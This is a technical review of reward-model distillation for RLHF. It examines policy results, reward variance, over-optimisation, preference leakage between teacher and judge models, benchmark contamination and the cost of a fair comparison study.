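A more accurate reward model is only useful if it leads to a better policy. Few distillation studies test this, because each reward model needs its own reinforcement learning run. Zhou and colleagues tested this for two of the eight methods they compared, the plain Bradley-Terry loss and RM-Distiller.

### RM-Distiller as a reward

The policy was Llama-3-8B, which was first fine-tuned on example conversations and then trained with three algorithms on prompts from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and ShareGPT. PPO, the oldest of the three, trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces answers whose reward exceeds the prediction. GRPO replaces that network's prediction with the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt, and DAPO is a later variant of GRPO. GPT-4o was the teacher for both reward models.

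The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge, again GPT-4o, compares the policy's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often the policy would win if the two answers were equally long. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's win rate was 8.86%.

| Prompts | Algorithm | Plain Bradley-Terry | RM-Distiller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
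| HH-RLHF | PPO | 14.32 | 16.90 | 2.58 |
| HH-RLHF | GRPO | 17.89 | 20.10 | 2.21 |
| HH-RLHF | DAPO | 18.25 | 20.52 | 2.27 |
| ShareGPT | PPO | 13.80 | 16.24 | 2.44 |
| ShareGPT | GRPO | 17.92 | 19.85 | 1.93 |
| ShareGPT | DAPO | 17.45 | 20.15 | 2.70 |

RM-Distiller leads in all six comparisons, with a win rate on average 2.4 points higher than the plain reward model's. This gain is modest compared with its lead of nine or ten points on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning with the plain reward model accounts for most of the improvement, raising the win rate by 7.7 points on average.

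With 805 prompts, the standard error is about 1.4 points for a win rate near 18% and about 1.9 points for the difference between two such rates. None of RM-Distiller's six leads would be convincing alone. Together they are stronger evidence, but all six presumably compare the same two reward models. So this RM-Distiller model is probably a better reward than this plain one, but nobody knows how much the gap would change if the researchers retrained both.

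Switching from PPO to GRPO raised scores by 3.2 to 4.1 points, more than switching the reward model did. With both prompt sets, GRPO with the plain distilled reward beat PPO with RM-Distiller's reward. However, GRPO probably used more data. The settings give it eight answers per prompt but don't give a number for PPO, which usually samples one, so GRPO may have learned from eight times as many answers. Still, a developer who runs PPO with a plain distilled reward model would do well to try GRPO before paying for RM-Distiller's extra teacher calls.

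Zhou and colleagues conclude from the length-controlled scores that the improvements reflect better answers instead of longer ones. Reinforcement learning did make the answers much longer, raising their average length from 1,017 to between 1,927 and 2,584. But averaged over the six runs, answers from policies trained on RM-Distiller were almost exactly as long as those from policies trained on the plain reward (2,246 and 2,251), so length can't explain the gap between the policies. RM-Distiller's weaker bias towards elaborate answers on RM-Bench therefore didn't produce a more concise policy.

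Two other benchmarks test how well the policy follows detailed instructions. On CFBench, RM-Distiller's lead is 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the measure. On FollowBench, the plain reward raised the share of instructions that the policy satisfied completely from 41.0% to between 46.2% and 48.6%. RM-Distiller added another 1.5 to 1.6 points each time. These gains are surprisingly similar, since the scores of separately trained policies would normally vary by more than this from one run to the next.

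The only test with human judges is a customer-service task for an online shop. Five experts rated a Qwen3-8B-based policy's answers to 1,000 internal test cases on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 3.1 before reinforcement learning, 3.4 with the plain reward, 3.5 with RM-Distiller and 3.6 with RM-Distiller plus rule-based rewards. The gain from 3.4 to 3.5, which Zhou and colleagues call a large margin, is a third of the gain from the plain reward. They report scores to one decimal, so the unrounded difference could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2.

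The study reports no policy results for SynRM, CLoud or RMBoost, so it can't show whether critiques or rewritten answers make a better reward. It also reports none for SteerLM, which is just as unfortunate. SteerLM was about as accurate as margin regression when both used the same pairs and scores, and it needs no extra teacher calls. A policy trained on it would have shown how much of the 2.4 points comes from simply using the teacher's scores.

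### Selecting answers instead of training a policy

Most other distillation studies go no further than best-of-N sampling, which takes less compute because the policy's weights don't change. CLoud's small gain over a scalar model was measured this way.

RMBoost also tested its reward models by having them pick among answers rather than by training a policy, although its introduction refers to a trained language model. Shen and colleagues had a fine-tuned model write nine answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked one. They then compared the picks using Gemini-Pro, a larger model they had trained on the dataset's human preferences. It generally preferred RMBoost's picks to those of the other synthetic-data methods. However, if the human preferences in a dataset favor longer answers, the judge will have learned to favor them too.

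The study that introduced RLCD trained policies, but with LLaMA models from 2023. The best evidence comparing a distilled reward with the judge it came from is also from that year.

### Using the judge directly as the reward

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) first compared labels from a language model with labels from people. The labeller was Google's PaLM 2 L, while the reward models and the policy came from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest version they used. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on the language model's labels to the starting policy 71% of the time on summarisation and 63% on helpful dialogue. With human labels, the figures were 73% and 64%. Evaluators who compared the two policies directly found them equally good. The language model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as the human labels.

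Lee and colleagues then removed the reward model. In direct RLAIF, the judge scores each of the policy's answers in three steps during reinforcement learning.

1. The judge reads the prompt and the answer, along with instructions for rating it from 1 to 10.
2. The system reads off the probability that the judge gives to each of the ten scores and computes their weighted average. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1.
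3. It rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1, which turns 7.1 into about 0.36.

The weighted average also solves the problem that tied judge scores cause for GRPO. Two answers that would both get a written 7 may have weighted averages of 7.1 and 6.8. Computing the average requires access to the judge's probabilities.

The researchers compared direct scoring with distillation on the summarisation task, using PaLM 2 XS as the judge in both conditions. Evaluators preferred the policy trained on direct scores to the starting policy 74% of the time, against 68% for the policy trained on a distilled reward model. When they saw summaries from the direct-scoring and distilled-reward policies side by side, they chose the one from direct scoring 60% of the time, significantly more than half.

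Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. Distillation loses some of the judge's knowledge, and the reward model also becomes less reliable during training. It learned from answers that the starting policy wrote, and as the policy changes, its answers look less and less like those examples. A general-purpose judge wasn't trained on that narrow set, so this problem affects it less. The experiment can't rule out a third explanation, that a small model is better at rating summaries than at comparing them. The distilled reward model learned from comparisons between two summaries, whereas the direct judge rated one summary at a time.

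This is evidence against distillation when the judge is no bigger than the student, because the student then saves little computation. A developer whose teacher is GPT-4o chooses instead between distilling a large judge and using a small one directly. Lee and colleagues didn't compare the resulting policies head to head, but the policy trained with the distilled large judge had a 71% win rate over the starting policy, and the one trained directly with the small judge had a 74% win rate. The small judge did at least as well even though it agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large one.

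Label accuracy still matters. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in how well their labels agreed with human judgments, and the better labels led to a significantly higher win rate.

### Turning written verdicts into rewards

Students that write their verdict pose another problem, because GRPO needs a number for each answer but they produce an "A" or a "B". The usual solution is to compare each sampled answer with one reference answer from the same policy and use the probability of the winning letter as the reward. But after the model has written an analysis, that probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues found that a related model, which rates one answer at a time, gave 42.3% of answers a probability below 0.1 and 46.0% a probability above 0.9, so most answers in a group would get almost the same reward as several others.

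Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) counts wins and ignores the probabilities. In the first version, the reward model compares every pair of answers in the group, and each answer gets 0.1 per win. If four answers win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, their rewards are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. GRPO subtracts the average, 0.15, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.11, which gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The choice of 0.1 doesn't affect these results because the division cancels it.

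Verdicts can contradict each other, as when answer 1 beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 1. RRC can collect several votes on each pair, then accept the verdicts with the clearest majorities first and drop any that would complete a cycle. Leaving out this correction lowered the AlpacaEval score by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

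The second version compares the policy's answers with anchors, a fixed set of answers that a reference policy generated before training. The anchors are fixed because anchors from the current policy would improve along with it, so an equally good answer would earn less and less reward.

The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, trained with GRPO to reason before it answers. All the reward models have 8 billion parameters and learned from the same 40,500 human preferences, so the results compare ways to use a generative reward model and don't test distillation. GPT-5 was the final judge for AlpacaEval.

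| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | – |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 h |
| Generative, probability of the letter | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 h |
| Generative, wins within the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 h |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 h |
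| Generative, anchors with eight votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 h |

The generative model does no better overall than the scalar one when the reward is the letter's probability, although generative models were clearly better at ranking pairs in a separate test by Wang and colleagues. Using a count of wins as the reward takes advantage of that ranking ability. The best version beats the scalar model by 8.1 points on AlpacaEval and 10.0 on WildBench. These gains are several times RM-Distiller's gain over the plain loss, but the policies, reward models and judges all differ.

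More computation doesn't fully explain the gain. When the probability method used as many judgements as RRC, it reached at most 32.8 on AlpacaEval with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 36.4 for counting wins within the group. However, the probability method, as described, compares each answer with a single reference answer, while RRC compares it with seven or eight others. Averaging the probabilities over eight other answers might work as well as counting wins, but Wang and colleagues don't report trying it.

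They also argue that RRC's rewards reflect how much better one answer is than another. This is doubtful for wins within the group. Whenever eight answers are ranked without contradictions, their rewards are 0.7, 0.6 and so on down to 0, however much the answers differ in quality. Anchors are better in this respect, since two equally good answers will beat mostly the same anchors and get similar rewards. But later in training, once the policy's answers all beat every anchor, they all get 0.8 and GRPO has nothing to learn from.

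The training times are also hard to explain. Wang and colleagues present anchors as needing less compute, but comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, more than the 28 needed to compare the answers with each other. Anchors would save comparisons only if there were three or fewer of them. With eight votes per comparison, the best result in the table took 512 judgements per prompt, and they don't explain how that added so little to the training time.

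### Accuracy as a guide to the policy

Generative reward models can rank responses much better than scalar ones and still produce a similar policy. *RewardBench 2* contains further examples of this mismatch. Six of the reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO started from versions of Tulu 8B, the policy's model family, and were trained on prompts like the policy's.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-N |
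|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 52.2 |
| 6 | 59.9 | 59.6 | 51.2 |

Accuracy varies by 8.8 points, but the policies' average scores vary by 0.9. The most accurate model led to a slightly worse policy than model 5, whose accuracy was 8.7 points lower. Across these six rows, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality is about 0.5, but a correlation that large would often arise by chance with only six pairs. For best-of-N, the correlation is about 0.3. The strong correlation with best-of-N that Malik and colleagues report therefore doesn't help much in choosing among reward models that are all reasonably good.

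In the RM-Distiller experiments, the students started from Qwen2.5 and the policy was a Llama model, so the warning from Malik and colleagues about mismatched base models applies. The mismatch may have held back both reward models. Reward models trained on different kinds of prompts from the policy's had a similar problem, doing well on the benchmark and in best-of-N sampling but worse in PPO.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the older benchmark, RewardBench, were correlated with worse policies after training.

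### Reward variance

One explanation is that accuracy only measures whether a reward model ranks answers correctly. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, the average squared difference between the score of each of a policy's answers to a prompt and the mean score of those answers.

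Suppose a policy writes four different answers equally often, and two reward models score them.

| | True quality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 4 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Second | 3 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Third | 2 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Worst | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | 0.000125 | 0.082 |

Basic policy-gradient training makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its reward is above average. The best answer's reward is 0.015 above average with model A and 0.425 above average with model B, so B pushes the policy towards that answer 28 times as strongly. B also pushes the second and third answers slightly in the wrong directions. If the policy has one adjustable number for each answer, the first small update raises average true quality 23 times as much with B as with A.

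Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on the same scale before comparing them, so model A's low variance isn't due to a narrow overall range of scores, which a developer could widen by multiplying them. It means that most of the model's range is used on answers that this policy hardly ever writes, such as gibberish or the work of a much better model. The same reward model can therefore have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so a single leaderboard is unlikely to suit every policy.

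Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance to an eighth of its value therefore doubles the minimum time. The result holds at any accuracy, including 100%. It doesn't apply to best-of-N sampling, which only requires the best answer to get the highest score, so Model A is a perfect reward model for that purpose.

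In their main experiment, the researchers used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy, and an existing reward model in place of human judgement. They trained five new reward models on the existing model's labels, varying how many of the pairs came from the policy. They made a sixth by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order.

| Pairs written by the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
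|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Squeezed true rewards | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The squeezed rewards were perfectly accurate but improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. The average of accuracy and variance predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

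The evidence that variance matters more than accuracy comes from only six reward models and depends heavily on the artificial one. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together, so either could be responsible. A second experiment with four public reward models shows that high variance isn't enough either. The least accurate model had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own reward the most, but without a matching gain in the true reward.

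In the table, reward models trained only on other models' answers were the most accurate on those answers and the least accurate on the policy's. Razin and colleagues found that such reward models worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause over-optimisation. The basic distillation pipeline also collects its pairs from a pool of other models. Collecting new human comparisons for each policy is expensive, but a teacher model can label the policy's own answers as cheaply as any others.

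### Variance in margin-trained and critique-based students

No distillation study seems to have measured reward variance, so its effect on these students can only be inferred. Margin regression trains the student to copy the gaps between the teacher's scores. Eight answers from one policy are often alike, and a teacher that scores in whole numbers may give most of them a 7. A student that copies these scores will have low variance on the answers where reinforcement learning needs high variance. The plain Bradley-Terry loss tends to increase variance, because it always pushes the scores of a pair further apart.

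RM-Distiller's corrected pairs should counteract this, because they train the student to change its score by four points or more for some small edits. Zhou and colleagues report smoother gradients and less fluctuation with RM-Distiller than with the plain reward. Either smaller or more consistent reward gaps could explain this result.

The choice of algorithm also matters. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes nearly all of model B's advantage in the example above, where the best answer gets 1.34 with model A and 1.49 with model B. Razin and colleagues say their conclusions extend to GRPO in practice, but low variance is probably a bigger problem with algorithms that skip this step. However, when all the answers are equally good, the division magnifies the reward model's small errors until they look like real differences.

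Critiques add less useful variance, because a student that reads or writes a critique may give the same answer different scores depending on the critique. Suppose real differences between answers contribute 0.09 to the variance and random differences between critiques contribute 0.16. Only 36% of the total variance of 0.25 then reflects quality. Averaging four critiques per answer would cut the random part to 0.04 and raise the useful share to 69%, but would take four times the computation. For CLoud and SynRM, a developer should therefore score the same answers several times before treating high variance as a good sign.

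### Over-optimisation

High variance makes the policy change quickly, so it also reaches the reward model's mistakes sooner. The standard study of this is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a large reward model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score. This is distillation from one reward model to another, so their results apply quite directly.

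The large model's score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. They measured the distance *d* as the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. For best-of-N sampling, the true gain followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where α describes how much the policy improves at first and β how quickly the reward model's errors take over. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. Halving β doubles both the best possible gain and the distance at which it occurs. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of the last d. Larger reward models and more training data generally delayed the decline.

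The formula also shows why best-of-N tests are a weak check for over-optimisation. The KL divergence from picking the best of N answers is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, so d is at most 1.14 for RMBoost's nine answers and 1.35 for CLoud's sixteen. Reinforcement learning can push d much higher. A reward model that picks well from sixteen ordinary answers may still give high scores to strange ones that only a trained policy would write.

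Later work partly confirms this picture. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, the true reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on a learned reward model than when it was trained on the true reward, and could fall if training went on long enough. Policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy. So accuracy matters in long runs, even where variance determines which reward model does better after the first pass. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) found that scoring answers with several reward models and penalising disagreement reduces overoptimisation. Small distilled students make such an ensemble practical to run, though students of the same teacher will share its biases.

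In the RM-Distiller experiments, Zhou and colleagues report one set of scores for each run, so readers can't see how scores changed during training. Each run made ten passes through the prompts with the KL loss switched off, which leaves the policy free to drift from its starting point. If the policy trained on the plain reward model had passed its peak by then, stopping earlier would have improved it and narrowed the 2.4-point gap. If neither policy had reached its peak, longer training might have widened the gap.

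A policy can also exploit two kinds of error in a distilled reward: the student can misjudge an answer that the teacher would have judged correctly, or it can copy the teacher's own mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists bias, overconfidence and unfamiliar inputs among the ways an AI judge can distort what the policy learns. Copying the teacher's margins more exactly reduces the first kind of error but preserves the second. Critiques written by the teacher can also pass on its mistakes, and a student that writes its own critiques can add new ones. A policy that has learned to score well with the teacher will also score well with a judge that has the same preferences, so the decline that Gao and colleagues saw might not show up in the win rate.

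## What a fair comparison would have to hold constant

RM-Distiller beat the plain Bradley-Terry loss by eight or nine points on RewardBench when starting from prompts alone. But it made more teacher calls and trained on more pairs, and Zhou and colleagues chose some of its settings using the same benchmark. Each of these differences could account for part of the lead, so a fair comparison has to remove them or measure their effect.

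### Teacher budget, training pairs and cost per score

A fair comparison would give each method the same teacher budget, because the money spent on extra calls could have labelled more pairs. Counting calls understates the difference in cost, because many of RM-Distiller's calls produce whole answers. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, an answer 300, an explanation 100 and the teacher's instructions about 150, and that a token the teacher writes costs four times as much as one it reads. One plain label then costs as much as reading about 870 tokens, while RM-Distiller's four calls cost as much as reading about 5,900. At equal cost, the plain loss should therefore be trained on nearly seven times as many prompts.

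Zhou and colleagues' test with less data comes close to this comparison. By the same estimate, RM-Distiller with 1,000 prompts needs a teacher budget about a third smaller than the plain loss with 10,000, but it scored 5.8 points higher on RewardBench with GPT-4o as the teacher and 4.6 higher with Qwen3-14B. The teacher budget therefore probably doesn't explain its lead over the plain loss. Its lead over SteerLM, which needs only the scoring call, is less certain. RM-Distiller with 1,000 prompts beat SteerLM with 10,000 by only 1.6 and 2.4 points.

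RM-Distiller also has the advantage of more training pairs, because its corrected pairs can double the training set to 20,000. A fair comparison would train the plain-loss model on a second ordinary pair for each prompt. This would be easy, because four models answer every prompt and the pipeline uses only one of the six possible pairs. If RM-Distiller's pairs still did better, the improvement could be attributed to the corrections themselves.

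Methods that use more computation per score also have an advantage, which accuracy tables omit if they list only the student's size. Suppose a prompt and answer take 500 tokens and a critique takes 120. If Qwen3-14B writes the critiques, SynRM runs a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student over 620 tokens each. The same computation could run a scalar model with about 21 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter CLoud student that writes 200 tokens should be compared with a scalar model of about 4 billion parameters, or a somewhat larger one if waiting time matters, since writing a token takes longer than reading one.

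### Tuning, students and training runs

Zhou and colleagues tried four values for each of RM-Distiller's text weights on the test benchmarks. If all four are equally good and chance moves each result by about a point (one standard deviation), the best will look about one point better than it is. The paper doesn't describe a similar search for the other methods.

A fair study would give every method the same number of trial runs, choose settings on separate validation pairs, and use the benchmarks only once, at the end. Ye and colleagues chose the learning rates for their smallest student on a separate validation set, but it had only 195 pairs. At 70% accuracy, that gives a standard error of 3.3 points, which is too large for choosing between similar settings. With 5,000 pairs, the standard error would be 0.6 points.

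The choice of student can favour either side. A small student has more to gain from corrections and critiques, but is worse at writing its own. Results from one 3-billion-parameter model may not carry over to larger models with better data. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on about 80,000 curated pairs with eight different losses. The plain Bradley-Terry loss scored highest on RewardBench, at 93.8, while a squared loss that pushed every pair towards the same fixed margin scored 92.3. RM-Distiller's loss uses a different margin for each pair, so this result doesn't test it directly, but it is a reason to check whether regression still helps a strong student.

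A comparison should therefore include at least two student sizes. It should also include both a base model and an instruction-following one, because SynRM's critiques helped base models but mostly hurt a model already trained on preferences.

The control for lucky training runs is to repeat every run with several random seeds and to use the same seeds for all methods.

Comparing policies after a fixed number of training passes favours the reward model whose policy happens to be near its peak at that point. It is better to save each policy at regular intervals and compare policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

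The students also trained on texts of at most 1,024 tokens, while the policies could write answers of up to 4,096. A fair comparison would make the two limits match, because a reward model may score answers longer than its training texts unreliably, and it is unclear which method this helps.

### When the teacher also judges the policy

GPT-4o taught both reward models that Zhou and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, and it also judged the resulting policies. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the model that supplies training data is related to the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a student on each set of answers. All three teachers then judged the students against each other.

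Their leakage score compares how two judges rate the same student. For one student it is

score = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

where the average is over its own teacher and the rival teacher. The final score is the mean for the two students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so the score is 10/50, or 20%. When the average win rate is 50%, the score equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points.

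The table shows the scores for Mistral-7B students with GPT and Gemini models as teachers and judges.

| What the student trained on | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's answers | 28.7 | 18.4 |
| Answers from an earlier student of the judge | 17.8 | 20.7 |
| Answers from a model in the same series as the judge | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| Answers from a model in the same family but another series | 3.3 | 2.2 |
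| The judge's preferences, with DPO | 7.7 | 2.7 |

Preferences leak much less than answers do. This helps distilled reward models, because the policy never trains directly on the teacher's text. Switching the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-4 Turbo reduces the leakage but doesn't remove it.

These scores give a rough estimate of the gap between a related and an unrelated judge for RM-Distiller. The gap is twice the leakage score times the average win rate. The policies in that study had win rates of about 18%, so GPT-4o would give a policy about 1 percentage point more than an unrelated judge if the leakage score were 2.7%, and 6.6 points more if it were 18.4%.

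Both reward models pass on GPT-4o's preferences, so leakage probably inflates both policies' gains over the starting model. It affects the comparison between them only if RM-Distiller passes on more, which it might, because its student also trains on GPT-4o's answers and corrections and could learn to reward GPT-4o's style. If the plain policy had a leakage score of 2.7%, the RM-Distiller policy would need about 9% for leakage to explain the whole 2.4-point lead. That is half the score for students trained directly on the judge's answers, so leakage could explain the whole lead but more likely explains only part of it.

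The leakage score measures only how far two judges disagree, so two judges with the same bias would score near zero. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had leakage scores between −1.5% and 2.3% when paired with each other, but these scores don't show that Llama 3.3 would be a good replacement judge.

When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the teachers do pass on a recognisable style. Having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style lowered one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. On pairs with human labels, however, paraphrasing didn't reduce GPT-4's bias towards its students. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of labelled examples reduced the bias from 17.8 to 7.3, where zero means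 no bias.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) provides more evidence that labels alone can pass on a teacher's preferences. Students that trained only on a teacher's labels for ordinary tasks moved towards its views on social questions, although the training data contained no opinion questions.

Judges can also favour their own model family when no teacher is involved. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open families compare answers from all four, for 9,312 judgements in total. They tested whether the same answers did better with a judge from their own family than with the other judges. In all four families the answers did better, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, which exceeds the median gap of 1.1 points between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval top ten. Measuring only whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to those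 of other families would confuse bias with quality. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi unbiased, largely because Qwen's answers were better.

*Play Favorites* (2025) also found family bias in GPT and Claude judges, using human ratings as the reference. Controlling for length barely changed the estimates, so AlpacaEval's length correction probably doesn't remove this bias. But in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the biases were small, and a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

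The simplest control is to label the data with one model and evaluate with an unrelated one, as *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) does. The choice of judge can change the conclusion. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with Qwen3-4B as the judge quickly earned higher rewards from it but improved little according to an independent judge.

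A better control is to train some policies with GPT-4o as the teacher and others with Qwen3-14B, then have a GPT model, a Qwen model and a model from a third family judge all of them. If RM-Distiller's lead with GPT-4o as the teacher is larger under the GPT judge than under the other two, the difference estimates leakage. Each judge should see every pair in both orders, because swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of Awuni and colleagues' pairs.

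### Overlap between the training data and the benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues drew their prompts from version 0.2 of the Skywork preference data. The first version had about 82,000 pairs, and after its release the RewardBench team warned that some prompts matched the benchmark. Liu and colleagues then searched for long runs of identical words and found 5,402 contaminated training prompts, mostly in a subset called Magpie Ultra. Llama 3.1 405B had generated that subset's prompts, and the RewardBench team suspects that the model was trained on the test prompts. A developer who uses a language model to write prompts can therefore end up with test questions in the training data without copying them from the benchmark.

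Version 0.2 removes the matches in Magpie Ultra, which leaves 445 contaminated prompts among about 77,000 pairs. A random sample of 10,000 pairs would contain about 58 of them. Since every method in the comparison used the same sample, these prompts can hardly explain large differences between the methods. Contamination matters more in comparisons with outside reward models, whose training data may be much more contaminated. Preference 700K, a popular dataset, has 15,349 contaminated prompts.

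Removing the contaminated pairs raised scores slightly, even though contamination should inflate them. After retraining, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model went from 92.5 to 93.1 on RewardBench, and the 27-billion-parameter model went from 93.8 to 94.3. Liu and colleagues suggest that the removed pairs expressed preferences that differ from RewardBench's. The changes are also small enough to be due to chance. The contamination test found matching prompts, not matching answers and labels, and a student gains little from seeing a prompt without the benchmark's answers.

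Two other features of the Skywork data are more likely to have affected the labelled setting, which kept the original answers. According to *RM-R1* (2025), every rejected answer in the Magpie Ultra subset contains a stray formatting marker that the chosen answers lack. The subset is about 30% of the data and is mostly mathematics and code. A student can rank its pairs correctly by looking for the marker, without learning to check the mathematics or code.

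This may explain the plain student's unexpectedly low Reasoning score in the labelled setting. It would also favour RM-Distiller, because the marker may survive the teacher's minimal edits, and a student can't use it to tell two answers apart if both contain it. The results fit this explanation, since with GPT-4o as the teacher, the four methods that use only the original answers and no critiques trailed RM-Distiller by at least 19 points on Reasoning. Deleting the marker from every answer and retraining all the students would control for this.

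About 11% of the training pairs come from OffsetBias, whose altered-instruction pairs resemble part of RewardBench's Chat Hard section. These pairs probably account for some of the plain student's much higher Chat Hard score in the labelled setting. A search for matching prompts can't detect this kind of overlap. A fair study would leave out training pairs built by the same method as a test set, or report the affected section separately.

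*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a careful procedure for handling ordinary overlap between training and test prompts. It removes any training prompt that matches a test prompt exactly, or that shares with one both a run of words and a specific detail, such as a quoted title or a name. Requiring the specific detail keeps prompts that share only stock phrases. The procedure removed 27 of 12,999 prompts.

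Using several benchmarks helps, because rankings depend on the test. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a reward model trained on the Infinity-Preference dataset scored 13.6 points higher on RewardBench, but 6.6 points lower on a test of human preferences, than one trained on 100,000 human preferences from the LMArena website.

### A design and what it would cost

A study could compare the plain loss, SteerLM, SynRM, CLoud, RMBoost and RM-Distiller using the same prompts, with GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B as teachers. It should train CLoud's scoring layer on the student's own critiques, as in the original recipe.

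The study should also train all eight combinations of RM-Distiller's three parts, to show how much each part adds alone and whether their effects overlap. The plain loss and the full method are two of the eight, so only six are extra.

Zhou and colleagues report that training one RM-Distiller student takes about 3 GPU-hours. The table uses the same figure for the other methods, although CLoud would need more because its student must write critiques for the whole dataset. Its estimates treat training time as proportional to the student's size and, for the equal-budget baseline, the number of pairs. Every row uses three seeds, and all but the last use both teachers.

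| Part of the study | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Six methods, 3B student | 36 | 108 |
| Six other combinations of RM-Distiller's parts | 36 | 108 |
| Plain loss with a second pair per prompt | 6 | 18 |
| Plain loss with RM-Distiller's teacher budget | 6 | 61 |
| Six methods, 8B student | 36 | 288 |
| Policies for four methods, one teacher | 12 | 1,920 |

The reward models need just under 600 GPU-hours in total, or about three days on a machine with eight GPUs. Policy training needs far more. Zhou and colleagues used 16 GPUs for it but don't report how long it took, so the table assumes ten hours per run. At that rate, training a policy for all 36 reward models in the first row would take 5,760 GPU-hours, so the design covers only four methods.

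Teacher calls are cheap unless the teacher has to take part in reinforcement learning. At $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, RM-Distiller's calls for 10,000 prompts would cost about $150, and every seed and student size could reuse the results. SynRM would need 800,000 critiques for each policy at the settings above, which would cost about $1,800 per run. Researchers could leave SynRM out of the policy experiments at first, or run it with an open teacher on their own machines.

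A fair comparison should plot accuracy against total compute, with several dataset sizes for each method. Total compute must include training any intermediate models, such as the three specialist teachers that Su and colleagues trained for each student. It must also include producing a stated number of scores, because SynRM may need little compute for 10,000 scores but a great deal for a million.

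The next question is how many test items the study needs. When two reward models answer the same items, only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between them. If these make up a share *q* of the items, then detecting a true difference *δ* with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about

n = 7.84 × q / δ²

items.

| Share that only one model gets right | Items to detect 1 point | Items to detect 2 points | Smallest difference detectable with 2,985 items |
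|---|---|---|---|
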